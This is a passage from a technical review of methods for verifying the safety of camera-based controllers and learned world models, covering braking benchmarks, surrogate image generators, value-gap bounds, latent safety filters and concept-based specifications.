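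Analysing one step at a time proved no cells safe, even those where the car is almost stationary and 60 m away. At 0.3 m/s, a car covers only 1.5 cm between decisions, but that can take it into the next cell. The analysis must then allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance a whole cell every twentieth of a second and hit the obstacle within about five seconds. Its computed speed may never fall, because one step of the weakest braking removes only 0.13 m/s, less than the range of speeds in a cell. Unrolling the loop to analyse several steps together helps, because three steps of braking remove 0.38 m/s. The team proved 384 cells safe with two steps unrolled and 2,669 with three. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

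Unexpectedly, a controller that acts less often was easier to verify. At 10 decisions a second, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but only 740 cells remained undecided, because the car moves further in each step relative to the size of a cell. A designer who wants a proof may therefore prefer a controller that performs slightly worse.

### Should a surrogate have latent variables?

A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of them corresponds to a sunny day. In one response to this problem, surveyed by Mitra and colleagues, Waite and colleagues (2023) combine a canonical model of the environment, which gives the ideal observation in each state, with a noise model fitted to data. They used the tool Verisig to verify a small car that has to climb a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car.

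In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latents harm verification, and they remove them. Designers introduced latents to vary the generated images, but a verifier has to consider every combination of latent values at every step. Because the values have no meaning, users choose wide ranges to be safe, and the analysis then covers many images that no camera would produce. The paper's surrogate, a deterministic world model, produces exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image for each state.

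They train the surrogate to be accurate where the controller is sensitive. To find those places, they cover small patches of a picture one at a time and record how much the controller's action changes, then give the influential pixels more weight in training. They also penalise any difference between the actions that the real and generated pictures produce. For MountainCar, a simulated car that has to reach a hilltop, this penalty reduced the deviation between runs with the surrogate and real runs from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of the state. The disadvantage is that the surrogate suits one particular controller. They acknowledge that if the penalty has too much weight, the surrogate fits the controller rather than the camera.

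On four simulated tasks, with the same verifier and starting sets, a GAN gave between 1.9 and 69 times as much uncertainty about the safety margin as the surrogate did. Most of the improvement came from removing the latents, since the surrogate was already much tighter without the penalty on actions. However, the tests favour removing latents, because three of the tasks use simple drawings in which the state determines the whole picture, so any variation that a latent adds is an error.

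Geng and colleagues also developed a better way to divide large starting sets. An undecided cell may contain both safe and unsafe states, which must be separated by splitting, or its states may all be safe but the bounds too loose to show it. For cells with loose bounds, their action-guided method tries halving the cell along each state variable in turn. It simulates a run from the centre of each half, adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs, and splits the cell along the variable with the largest total.

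This choice matters when the camera image doesn't show part of the state. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a single image doesn't show the cart's speed. The speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart will be in later images. A rule based only on the safety margin split along cart speed 6% of the time and left 63% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. The action-guided rule split along cart speed 34% of the time and left 8% undecided. But on a braking task with four variables, it left 56% undecided, even though the starting distances spanned only 2 m and the analysis covered only 20 steps.

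Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a deterministic surrogate has no variation to bound. For the car at the stop sign, such a model produces the same picture at 12 m whether it is noon or dusk. They keep latent variables but give each one a physical meaning.

The two groups agree that latents without a physical meaning make verification worse. They disagree about whether the surrogate should vary. Akinwande and colleagues, who think it should, have the better argument for any vehicle that works outdoors. A deterministic surrogate suits a camera in a closed room with fixed lamps, but elsewhere it leaves out the conditions e that made the sensor map so hard to model.

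When latents have no meaning, a very narrow range of them can also look like a range of conditions, as the braking benchmark shows. Cai and colleagues describe the generator's four latents as following a standard normal distribution, in which about two thirds of values lie between −1 and 1, but their verification covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. If they trained the generator on the full distribution, all four latents fall in that range about four times in a billion. The analysis then covers little more than one picture per distance, almost as if the generator were deterministic.

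### Sun altitude as an input

For the colour version of the braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues use a single latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. Together with the state variables, it forms a box of conditions that is easy to interpret. The verification covers the images that the surrogate generates for every sun altitude in that range.

The state enters the surrogate at the start and determines the layout of the picture. One layer turns it into a coarse 4 × 4 grid of features, and three more stages each double the resolution, up to 32 × 32. The latent enters only near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

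h → (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z),

where h is one channel of the feature grid or the picture, and γ and β are linear functions of the latent plus a constant. This brightens, darkens or tints a whole channel at once. The surrogate applies the operation twice, to the last feature grid and to the finished picture. Everything except this multiplication consists of layers that standard verifiers handle, and a standard bound exists for the product of two limited quantities.

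The team trained the model on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 240 approaches to the parked car and kept the sun fixed during each one. The model has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in Cai and colleagues' colour GAN. Training takes about 30 seconds.

This simple structure limits how the sun's altitude can change the image. For a fixed state, each application of FiLM multiplies by a linear function of the altitude, so every pixel is at most a quadratic function of it before a final squashing step. A quadratic fits gradual brightening well, but it fits a narrow moving shadow poorly because the shadow takes a pixel from light to dark and back within a few degrees. The model might therefore smooth away effects like the aircraft's own shadow, which misled Boeing's taxiing system.

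The analysis also lets the sun's altitude take a new value at every step. A proof must therefore cover a sun that jumps between the horizon and the zenith, as well as the steady sun of a real approach. This keeps the analysis sound for real approaches, but makes safety harder to prove than necessary.

### From simulation to backward analysis

The verification procedure first applies methods that need little computation. For each of the 10,000 cells, it simulates thousands of runs from random starting states and latent values. If a run ends in a crash and a more precise calculation confirms the crash, the procedure marks the whole cell as falsified, even if some of its states are safe.

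For the other cells, it computes a sound over-approximation of the reachable set step by step. If this fails, it tightens the bounds and splits the cell into up to 36 parts, then tries unrolling, which it calls symbolic analysis. For the remaining parts, it follows the reachable set forwards to an intermediate step and works backwards from the obstacle to show that no state in that set can lead to a crash in the time left. A cell counts as verified only when all its parts are verified.

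This procedure decided every cell on the grey-image version, with Cai and colleagues' GAN as the surrogate. Simulation falsified 3,464 cells. Step-by-step bounds verified 2,208, tightening and splitting added 551, and the backward analysis added 3,774. Unrolling added only three, which Akinwande and colleagues cannot yet explain. All but one of the 3,868 cells (38% of the benchmark) that Cai and colleagues had left undecided proved to be safe, so nearly all of the uncertainty had come from the earlier method.

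| Braking benchmark (10,000 cells) | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey, 20 Hz | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | see below |
| Cai and colleagues, grey, 10 Hz | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 | 374 |
| Cai and colleagues, colour, 10 Hz | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey, 20 Hz | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour, 20 Hz | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

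Akinwande and colleagues call a cell resolved if they have either proved it safe or found a crash. They resolved the whole grey benchmark, proving 65% of it safe and finding crashes in the rest. For the colour version, they resolved over 80% and proved 47% safe. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

Most of the crashes start from states where the car could not stop in time even with perfect perception. Full braking slows this car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. States from which even immediate full braking ends in a collision make up about 32% of the grid's area. The falsified cells make up 35%, and some of the difference comes from cells that straddle the boundary between these states and the rest. Within the surrogate, the controller therefore avoids a collision from nearly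 every state where that is possible.

The comparison of computing times is less clear. Akinwande and colleagues compare their 1,043 hours, or 43 days on one Nvidia H100 processor, with 374 hours for the earlier method. But Cai and colleagues give the 374 hours for the 10 Hz controller, and they added up times from different kinds of machine. Akinwande and colleagues also describe their colour results as the first for this benchmark, but this is true only at 20 Hz, because Cai and colleagues had already settled 92% of the colour version at 10 Hz.

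The colour result also depends on a simpler perception network. The original network uses attention layers, as transformers do, and verifiers still bound these poorly. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network whose average distance error is 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for a network of the original design and size. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with the larger one. Current methods therefore work better with the less accurate network. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error.

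A colour image in this benchmark consists of 3,072 numbers, whereas LaneNet's input images for the lane-keeping vehicle each have 393,216. Cai and colleagues warn that computation time could also grow exponentially with more than two state variables, because each new variable multiplies the number of cells.

### How closely the images match the camera

The grey benchmark has the most complete proof, but its surrogate reproduces the camera's images poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared images from each surrogate with simulator frames they had not used for training, using a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. The grey GAN scored 0.45, getting the average brightness about right but losing the structure of the scene. The colour GAN scored 0.49, and their own colour model scored 0.82. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GANs, because Akinwande and colleagues trained their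 model on frames from the same simulated town as the test frames and gave it the correct sun altitude for each one. The GANs' training images are unpublished and may show a different scene.

All the surrogates do better on taxiing, partly because an 8 × 16 picture of a runway has much less detail to reproduce. The distilled GAN scored 0.85, and a new model of the same size scored 0.90.

All these scores measure similarity to a simulator. The taxiing images come from X-Plane, the braking images that Akinwande and colleagues used come from CARLA, and the cart and pendulum images come from simple drawing programs. Akinwande and colleagues leave training on real camera data to future work and state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Results from a simulator may not carry over to a real vehicle, though they cite evidence that failures found in learned world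 models also occur in real systems. An engineer can check such a failure by recreating it on the vehicle. A safety proof can't be checked this way, because it covers every image the surrogate can produce and stops applying if the camera delivers even one image outside that set.

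## Learning the state space and verifying inside it

Contracts, error rates and camera surrogates all start from a short list of state variables, such as the offset and heading of an aircraft. For some tasks nobody can write that list. A robot that folds a shirt needs to know the shape of the whole cloth. Approximating the cloth by a grid of 50 × 50 points gives a state with 7,500 coordinates, and the camera can't see the points inside a fold. A spilled liquid has no fixed parts to track. In a crowd, the number of people keeps changing, and safety depends partly on where each person means to walk.

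*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for deformable objects. It adds that even when engineers know the right variables, training a network to estimate them takes many images labelled with the true state, which are often impractical to collect.

The alternative is to learn the state as well. One network, the encoder, summarises camera images as a latent state, a vector of numbers or bits. A second network predicts how the latent state changes with each action. Together they form a learned world model, and engineers analyse safety inside it. They can measure the model's error on as many recorded steps as they like by comparing the latent state it predicts with the one the encoder computes from the next image. A hand-written model of a shirt would also have errors, but these would be hard to measure without a way to measure the shirt's true shape. If the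 learned model's error is small enough, a result proved in the model should hold approximately for the real process.

### A finite model learned from experience

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM need a model with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trains a network to build such a model from the behaviour of a controller that already works. The controller, or policy, comes from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The paper treats the real process as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. This MDP has continuous states and unknown transition probabilities.

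The variational auto-encoded MDP has an encoder φ that turns each real state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, which gives 512 to 65,536 latent states. The model also learns transition probabilities and rewards for the latent states, and a simplified policy that chooses actions from the latent state alone. This policy then replaces the original one on the real system, and the guarantees hold only for the simplified policy.

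The encoder copies labels such as "the cart has left the track" from the real state into bits reserved for them, so a failure in the real process is always a failure in the model. Somebody has to specify what counts as failure, because the method learns only how the system behaves.

A characteristic failure that can occur in training is posterior collapse, in which the encoder learns to ignore its input. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the latent space shrank to two states when the network sampled past experience uniformly. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the encoder for using many latent states and by replaying rarely seen transitions more often.

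### The value-gap bound

The distance between the model and the real process depends on two losses, both averaged over the states and actions that occur when the simplified policy runs on the real system. The reward loss is

L_R = the average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|,

where R is the real reward and R̄ the model's. The transition loss is

L_P = the average distance between φP(· | s, a) and P̄(· | φ(s), a).

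The first distribution in L_P comes from letting the real process take one step and encoding the result, and the second is the model's prediction. For a finite model, the distance between them is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Engineers want to know how far these losses can shift a long-run quantity. Let Q(s, a) be the expected sum of all future rewards after taking action a in state s, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Q̄ is the same quantity in the model, and D is the average of |Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)|.

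Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The immediate rewards differ by L_R on average. A wrong prediction of the next latent state adds at most γK·L_P, where K limits how much the value can differ between two latent states. Even after a correct prediction, the real next state and its latent counterpart may have different values, which is the same gap one step later. In a long run, the states visited one step later have the same distribution as the states visited now, so this part is at most γD. Therefore

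D ≤ L_R + γK·L_P + γD, and so D ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ).

Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound of this form, extending work by Gelada and colleagues, and compute K from the finite model. They assume that rewards lie between −½ and ½, that the encoder preserves the labels, and that the process is ergodic, which roughly means it keeps returning to the states it visits. Training that restarts after every episode satisfies the ergodicity assumption.

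For safety, the relevant quantity is the probability of ever reaching a failure, again discounted by γ per step. It lies between 0 and 1, so K is 1 and the reward loss drops out:

D ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the gap is at most 0.099. If the model checker computes discounted failure probabilities, they differ from the real ones by at most 9.9 percentage points on average.

Because of discounting, such a result gives little weight to distant failures, whereas an invariant set covers unlimited time. With γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a failure 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much. Raising γ to 0.999 gives distant failures more weight, but the bound for the same loss rises to 0.999, which barely constrains a probability.

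### Measuring the transition loss

Nobody knows the real transition probabilities, so L_P has to be estimated from runs. At each step, engineers look up the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually occurred and subtract it from 1. The average of these numbers estimates an upper bound on L_P. To get within ε of that upper bound with probability 1 − δ, they need

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

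steps. In their experiments, Delgrange and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5%, which requires 33,424 steps. But at γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies every error in L_P by 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the result. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes about 3.3 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form assumes independent samples, whereas consecutive steps of one run depend on each other.

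The measured losses are far too large for the bound to be useful. Delgrange and colleagues tested five small simulated tasks, including CartPole, MountainCar and a moon landing. The simplified policies eventually performed about as well as the originals, but the estimated transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. At γ = 0.99, that gives a bound between 20 and 59 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. They write that the measured values themselves bound the gap, but under their formula this is true only if γ is at most ½.

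The same three researchers improved the training in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). Their new method produces simplified policies up to ten times faster and uses the finite model to check how soon the system may fail. The estimated transition losses ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 with γ = 0.99, so the bound was still between 13 and 64.

Delgrange and colleagues expect the true loss, L_P, to be lower than the estimate in many cases. For example, if the real process moves to one of two latent states with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, L_P is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. This gap arises only when the real process is random. In a deterministic process, the distance between the real next state and the model's prediction is exactly 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that state, so the estimate does not overstate the loss. This is the case for CartPole and MountainCar,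 which both follow fixed equations of motion.

Even good models have high losses because of how the states are grouped. Suppose a car moves 0.15 m per step and each latent state covers 0.6 m of road. The car leaves its cell on one step in four, so the best prediction is a 25% chance of leaving. The loss is then 0.25 on the steps where the car stays and 0.75 on the others, or 0.375 on average. Smaller cells don't help. With 0.06 m cells, the car lands two or three cells ahead about equally often, and the loss rises to 0.5 because a miss by one cell counts as a complete miss in total variation. Both models still predict the car's average speed perfectly. A bound of 37 is therefore poor evidence that a model is bad, but it does mean nobody has certified the model.

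### Which states the bound covers

A small loss would still allow a large gap in some states, because D is an average over the states that the policy visits. An average gap of 0.099 could mean a gap of 0.99 on 10% of the steps and none on the rest. The policy of a mostly safe system rarely visits dangerous states, so gaps there add little to the average.

The average loss can be low even if the model can't predict when the system will fail. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the encoder maps every safe state to one latent state and every failure to another, and that the system fails once in 10,000 steps. The model predicts only that each step has a 0.01% probability of failure, and the transition loss is about 0.0002. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.02, which is excellent, but the model can't distinguish an upright pole from one that is about to fall.

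Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If s₁ and s₂ share a latent state, their discounted failure probabilities differ by at most

γL_P / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the process spends in s. If each of the two states accounts for one step in 10,000, the last factor is 20,000. In a continuous process, a single state usually has probability zero, so the bound is infinite.

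These experiments also gave the encoder the true physical state instead of camera images. They show that a learned state can simplify a known state, which is easier than replacing a state that nobody can write down.

### Filters that look ahead in latent space

Sixteen bits can't describe a rope or a pile of laundry in much detail. Latent safety filters, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed in 2025, use the latent states of a learned world model to handle failures that are hard to specify. They adapt Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure.

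People can often recognise a spill in a picture even though they can't define one. The filter therefore uses a classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, that is positive when the latent state z looks acceptable and negative when it looks like a failure. That alone isn't enough, because a robot may be in an acceptable state from which failure is already unavoidable. The filter also needs a safety value V, which satisfies

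V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a))},

where f is the learned prediction of the next latent state. V(z) is the worst margin that the system will ever experience from z onwards if it always chooses the best available action.

The car at the stop sign shows the difference between ℓ and V. Here ℓ is the distance d to the sign. Braking is always the best action, so V is the barrier function used earlier for this car, B = d − v²/(2b). At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², a car 8 m from the sign has ℓ = 8 and V = −2, which means that it has not yet passed the sign but will, even if it brakes.

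Whenever the robot's ordinary controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter replaces the action with the one with the highest predicted value. The ordinary controller can be anything, including a person with a joystick.

If ℓ and f were exact and V solved the equation everywhere, the filter would keep the robot safe whenever safety was possible. For the car, a computer can solve the equation on a grid of distances and speeds. For a latent state with 50 dimensions, a grid with only ten values per dimension would need 10⁵⁰ cells, so in practice another network has to approximate V. The filter then depends on learned versions of ℓ, f and V, and an error in any of them can make a dangerous action look safe. Nath and colleagues say that methods of this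 kind often rely on heuristic approximations and give no sound reachability guarantee.

Searching for the best action makes such errors more dangerous, because a filter that picks the action with the highest value tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates. Overestimates are most likely in situations unlike the training data, so one later variant detects unfamiliar latent states and uses conformal prediction to calibrate the filter. Others use smooth barrier functions in latent space, or learn a barrier certificate together with the world model.

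### Planning with a calibrated error margin

Nath and colleagues bound the learned model's errors directly. Their method, SLS², plans several steps ahead in latent space and leaves a margin around the plan for the measured error.

The encoder and predictor learn from recorded images and actions. A single image doesn't show how fast anything moves, so the latent state also includes the differences between recent encodings. Training penalises errors over several predicted steps, and a separate loss term stops the encoder from mapping all images to the same point. On Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target pose, the full method succeeded in 83.5% of runs without safety constraints. Success fell to 24.5% with single-step training, and to 1% when a plain history of two encodings replaced the latent state.

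To measure the error, the team compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next image, for transitions that they kept out of training:

e = s⁺ − f(s, u),

where s is the latent state, u the action and s⁺ the latent state that followed. Another network estimates the typical shape Σ(s, u) of the error for each state and action, and conformal prediction sets its size. The result is an ellipsoid,

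all e with eᵀ Σ(s, u)⁻¹ e ≤ q,

that contains the error of one step with the chosen probability. For a plan of T steps with a total failure probability δ, the union bound gives each step δ/T.

These transitions need no labels, which is a real advantage over contracts and the earlier conformal bounds.

The constraint checker is a small classifier that needs labels. It scores each latent state, with higher scores for safer states. The team sets a threshold η so that only a share δ of held-out images that violate the constraint score above it. The planner accepts only states that score at least η. It must also stay inside an ellipsoid fitted to the calibration data so that it doesn't rely on predictions about unfamiliar states.

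System level synthesis, an established technique from control theory, then chooses a plan together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. It computes how far the errors can push the system from the plan at each step despite the corrections, which gives a tube of latent states around the plan. The planner requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraint, with a margin that grows as errors accumulate.

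According to the theorem, the latent state stays in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ if the error scores during operation are exchangeable with the calibration scores. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on randomised runs with varied starts and goals, but the safe planner still chooses different actions from the policy that produced those runs. The theorem also uses a linear approximation of the learned dynamics to describe deviations from the plan. The calibration doesn't cover the error of that approximation because it measures only prediction error.

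A guarantee that the latent state stays in the tube is also weaker than a guarantee of safety, which requires the checker to be right about every state in the tube. The checker's calibration covers only randomly sampled violations, and a planner that searches for trajectories the checker accepts may find the checker's mistakes more often than random sampling would. The checker is also limited to the information about the scene that the encoder has kept.

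### What the tests show

The team tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, with 35 random start and goal pairs each. Reacher limited the angle of one joint. In the cube task, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm. In the rope task, two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that were safe, then the share that were safe and reached the goal.

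| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints, no error margin | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No constraints | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The second row is the best evidence for the error margin, because that planner uses the same world model and checker but still violates the constraint in most cube runs. The margin adds little computing time, and SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision. However, 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 8%.

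The filter did badly on two of the tasks. On the rope task it was safe in 13 of 35 runs, compared with 19 for the unconstrained planner, though a difference of that size could be chance. Nath and colleagues report that the filter's value function did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. They ran the filter as a competitor to their own method, and its designers might have tuned it better. Even so, the filter worked perfectly on one task and never on another, with no warning of which to expect, so an uncalibrated V is weak evidence of safety.

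All three constraints have simple formulas in physical quantities, so the simulator could label every training image automatically. Even the rope's shape reduces to its reach, height and width, and the obstacle is an ellipsoid in those three dimensions. For a spill or a torn cloth, people would have to label the images, and their errors would carry over into the checker. The team also tried the rope task on real robot arms, but only with the planner without safety constraints. The safety results come from simulations in which a hand-written state was available, so the cases that motivate learning the state remain untested.

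### World models that carry their own certificates

So far, each model serves one task and one policy, and engineers measure its error once. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes models that persist across tasks and carry an up-to-date measure of their own reliability. The paper is a research agenda with four components and no experiments. Delgrange illustrates the components with a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse.

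The agent would learn from a reward that a program derives from a formal specification, in this case "eventually deliver the package and always avoid collisions". Such specifications are written in temporal logic. Delgrange notes that learning from the usual version of this logic is intractable in general, and recommends a discounted version that an agent can learn from a limited number of samples.

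Verification would happen during learning. One route is safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it improves performance in all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite problems.

A third component would update the error bounds as the agent moves into new situations. Delgrange, who helped develop the value-gap bound, calls current estimates of this error conservative and often static. Suppose the robot has trained in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that would make deliveries faster. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data include none of the forklifts that drive there. An error estimate averaged over past visits would barely reflect the problem. Under the proposal, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the agent had enough data about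 it.

In entirely new situations, a large language model would write a small world model as a program in the language of a model checker such as PRISM. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model would revise the specification and write a new program, and the model checker would return counterexamples for the language model to address. The agent would then try the resulting policy, collect new data and repeat the process.

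Marking unexplored routes as uncertified sensibly addresses the weakness of averaged bounds. The language-model loop is harder to trust because the model checker compares the program with the specification but checks neither against the actual warehouse. A program that omits the forklifts can pass every check, and the omission is discovered only when the robot encounters one. If the language model also revises the specification, it can remove a counterexample by weakening the requirement. Delgrange acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that drift in the model or the specification can amplify errors.

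### Error bounds from reduced-order modelling

Engineers built compressed models of physical systems for control long before anyone trained a neural world model. In the preprint *Reduced-Order Models*, independent researcher Ghosh (2026) argues that these older models had an error bound available before the controller acted on a prediction, and that learned world models still lack one. Ghosh does not discuss Delgrange's agenda, but the comparison challenges it.

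The main example is a system that controlled a data centre's cooling in the early 2010s. Engineers recorded the air temperature at about 100 points under many conditions, then used proper orthogonal decomposition to find a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the recordings. Ten or fewer weights were enough to describe the whole temperature field, including between sensors. A model predicted how the weights would change with the heat load and the air conditioners' settings, and the controller used these predictions to choose the settings. According to Ghosh, this reduced cooling energy by tens of percent compared with cautious fixed settings.

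The system also bounded the error of each prediction, based on where the prediction fell relative to the recorded conditions. Between recorded conditions, the bound was a few percent. Outside them, it rose to about ten percent, though errors at single points could be larger. The system treated predictions more than a few tens of seconds ahead as unreliable. Ghosh proposes this as an acceptance test for any model that controls critical equipment. For every action it proposes, the model must predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or report that it cannot.

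Ghosh notes that the older models have serious limits too. Sums of fixed patterns work badly when something moves. A sharp boundary between hot and cold air that travels past 100 sensors produces about 100 different recordings, and no small set of patterns reproduces them all. Engineers also had to recalibrate the model for each building, and the certified predictions covered less than a minute. Learned models handle motion better, transfer between sites more easily and predict further ahead, but they come without certificates. Ghosh therefore suggests combining the two, so that a learned model generates actions and a verified reduced model can block them.

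Ghosh is right that an averaged bound such as Delgrange's would not pass this test. SLS² comes closer because its error ellipsoid depends on the state and action and is available before the robot moves. But its probability is still an average over the calibration data, and Ghosh points out that conformal guarantees are weakest when a controller does something new. Ghosh overstates the contrast with the older bound, which also depended partly on measurement because engineers fitted some of its model's constants at the site.

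The suggested veto works for a data centre because engineers know that the state is a temperature field and can measure it with thermometers. Nobody has the verified reduced model that a veto would need for a folded shirt or a crowd, so the only available check is another learned model.

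## Writing safety properties in terms of learned concepts

People usually state safety rules in everyday concepts, such as "a car must brake if there is a pedestrian in the road" or "a robot must not spill the drink". To check such a rule, a verifier needs a predicate (a function that returns true or false) for each concept. An engineer can write one by hand for "closer than 10 m". But Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard, if not impossible, to write one for "stop sign" in terms of pixels.

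For many concepts, trained networks are therefore the only practical source of predicates, as with the failure classifier in the latent safety filters. Specifying only whole-system behaviour avoids the need for learned predicates in a rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object", but not in a rule that treats a stop sign differently from a billboard. Writing properties in terms of concepts also lets regulators read them.

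### A second network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues supply the missing predicate with a second network. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a specification network, trained only to recognise stop signs. The property is

for all images x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

The verifier encodes both networks in one query, giving every neuron in f and g a variable and a constraint. It then adds g(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ decelerate, and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If none exist, the property holds. Otherwise, the solution contains an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f does not output "decelerate". The query does not have to specify which neuron belongs to which network, so the team only had to make small changes to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

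They tested a simpler version on handwritten digits and on 16 × 16 pixel pictures of ten kinds of German traffic sign. In this version, f classifies a picture, g detects a single class, and the property requires f to output that class whenever g detects it. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 12 neurons each. For the digits, one check timed out and all the others found counterexamples. For the traffic signs, the verifier proved the property for every network.

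The traffic-sign result is surprising because "all images" includes random static, on which there is little reason to expect two separately trained networks to agree, and nothing in training enforced the property. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains it. Another possibility is that some of the specification networks never output yes, which would make the property true regardless of f. Each sign detector had only 15 hidden neurons, and the paper doesn't report how often the detectors output yes. A verifier could settle this by searching for any image with g(x) = yes, and a proof of this kind should always include such a check.

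Because the property also covers images of static, many counterexamples are static. Xie and colleagues therefore tried a property that applies only to images that an autoencoder reproduces to within ε. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually works badly on inputs unlike its training data. The counterexamples they show for this property look like digits, whereas without the autoencoder they found none close to the original data. However, the property then depends on another learned concept, "a realistic image", which has errors of its own.

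Later work tries to handle larger networks. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods like this one cannot scale to large inputs and networks, and uses relaxation-based bounds instead. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expresses rules, such as that a controller must turn right if the image indicates a right turn, as bounds on a few learned latent variables.

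### When the second network is wrong

Let S be the set of images that really show a stop sign, G the images for which g answers yes, and B the images for which f brakes. The designer wants every image in S to be in B. The proof establishes that every image in G is in B, and therefore

S ∩ G ⊆ B.

The proof gives no information about the signs that g misses. If mud covers half of a sign and g does not detect it, the property holds whether or not the car brakes. The proof also requires f to brake for every billboard that g misclassifies as a sign, which could be dangerous on a motorway.

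The proof does limit how often f can fail, because f can only ignore signs that g misses. If g misses 2% of signs, f ignores at most 2%. This limit depends on the mix of images, because g may miss far more than 2% of signs in fog.

### Concepts as directions in an embedding space

A specification network needs labelled images for each new concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text, and it is trained so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic" is the average of the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The cosine of the angle between this direction and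 an image's vector measures how strongly the concept is present in the image.

Each property compares how strongly two concepts are present. For example, if a classifier predicts "truck", then "wheels" should be more strongly present than "ears". This tests whether the prediction is based on sensible concepts.

CLIP's image encoder is too large to include in the query. The classifier in the study, a ResNet18, also summarises each image as a vector w of 512 numbers, from which one linear layer computes the scores of ten classes. The team therefore fitted a map Mw + d that predicts CLIP's vector from w. When two cosines are compared, the length of Mw + d cancels, and "wheels > ears" becomes

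(q₁ − q₂) · (Mw + d) > 0,

where q₁ and q₂ are the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length one. This is linear in w, and so is the condition that "truck" has the highest score. A solver needs at most a few seconds to find the largest violation in a given box of vectors.

The tests used RIVAL10, which has 26,000 images in ten classes, labeled for 18 attributes. Pairing each class's common attributes with the remaining ones gave 522 properties. The fitted map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. The properties for trucks and cars mostly held on individual test images, except for some that involved text.

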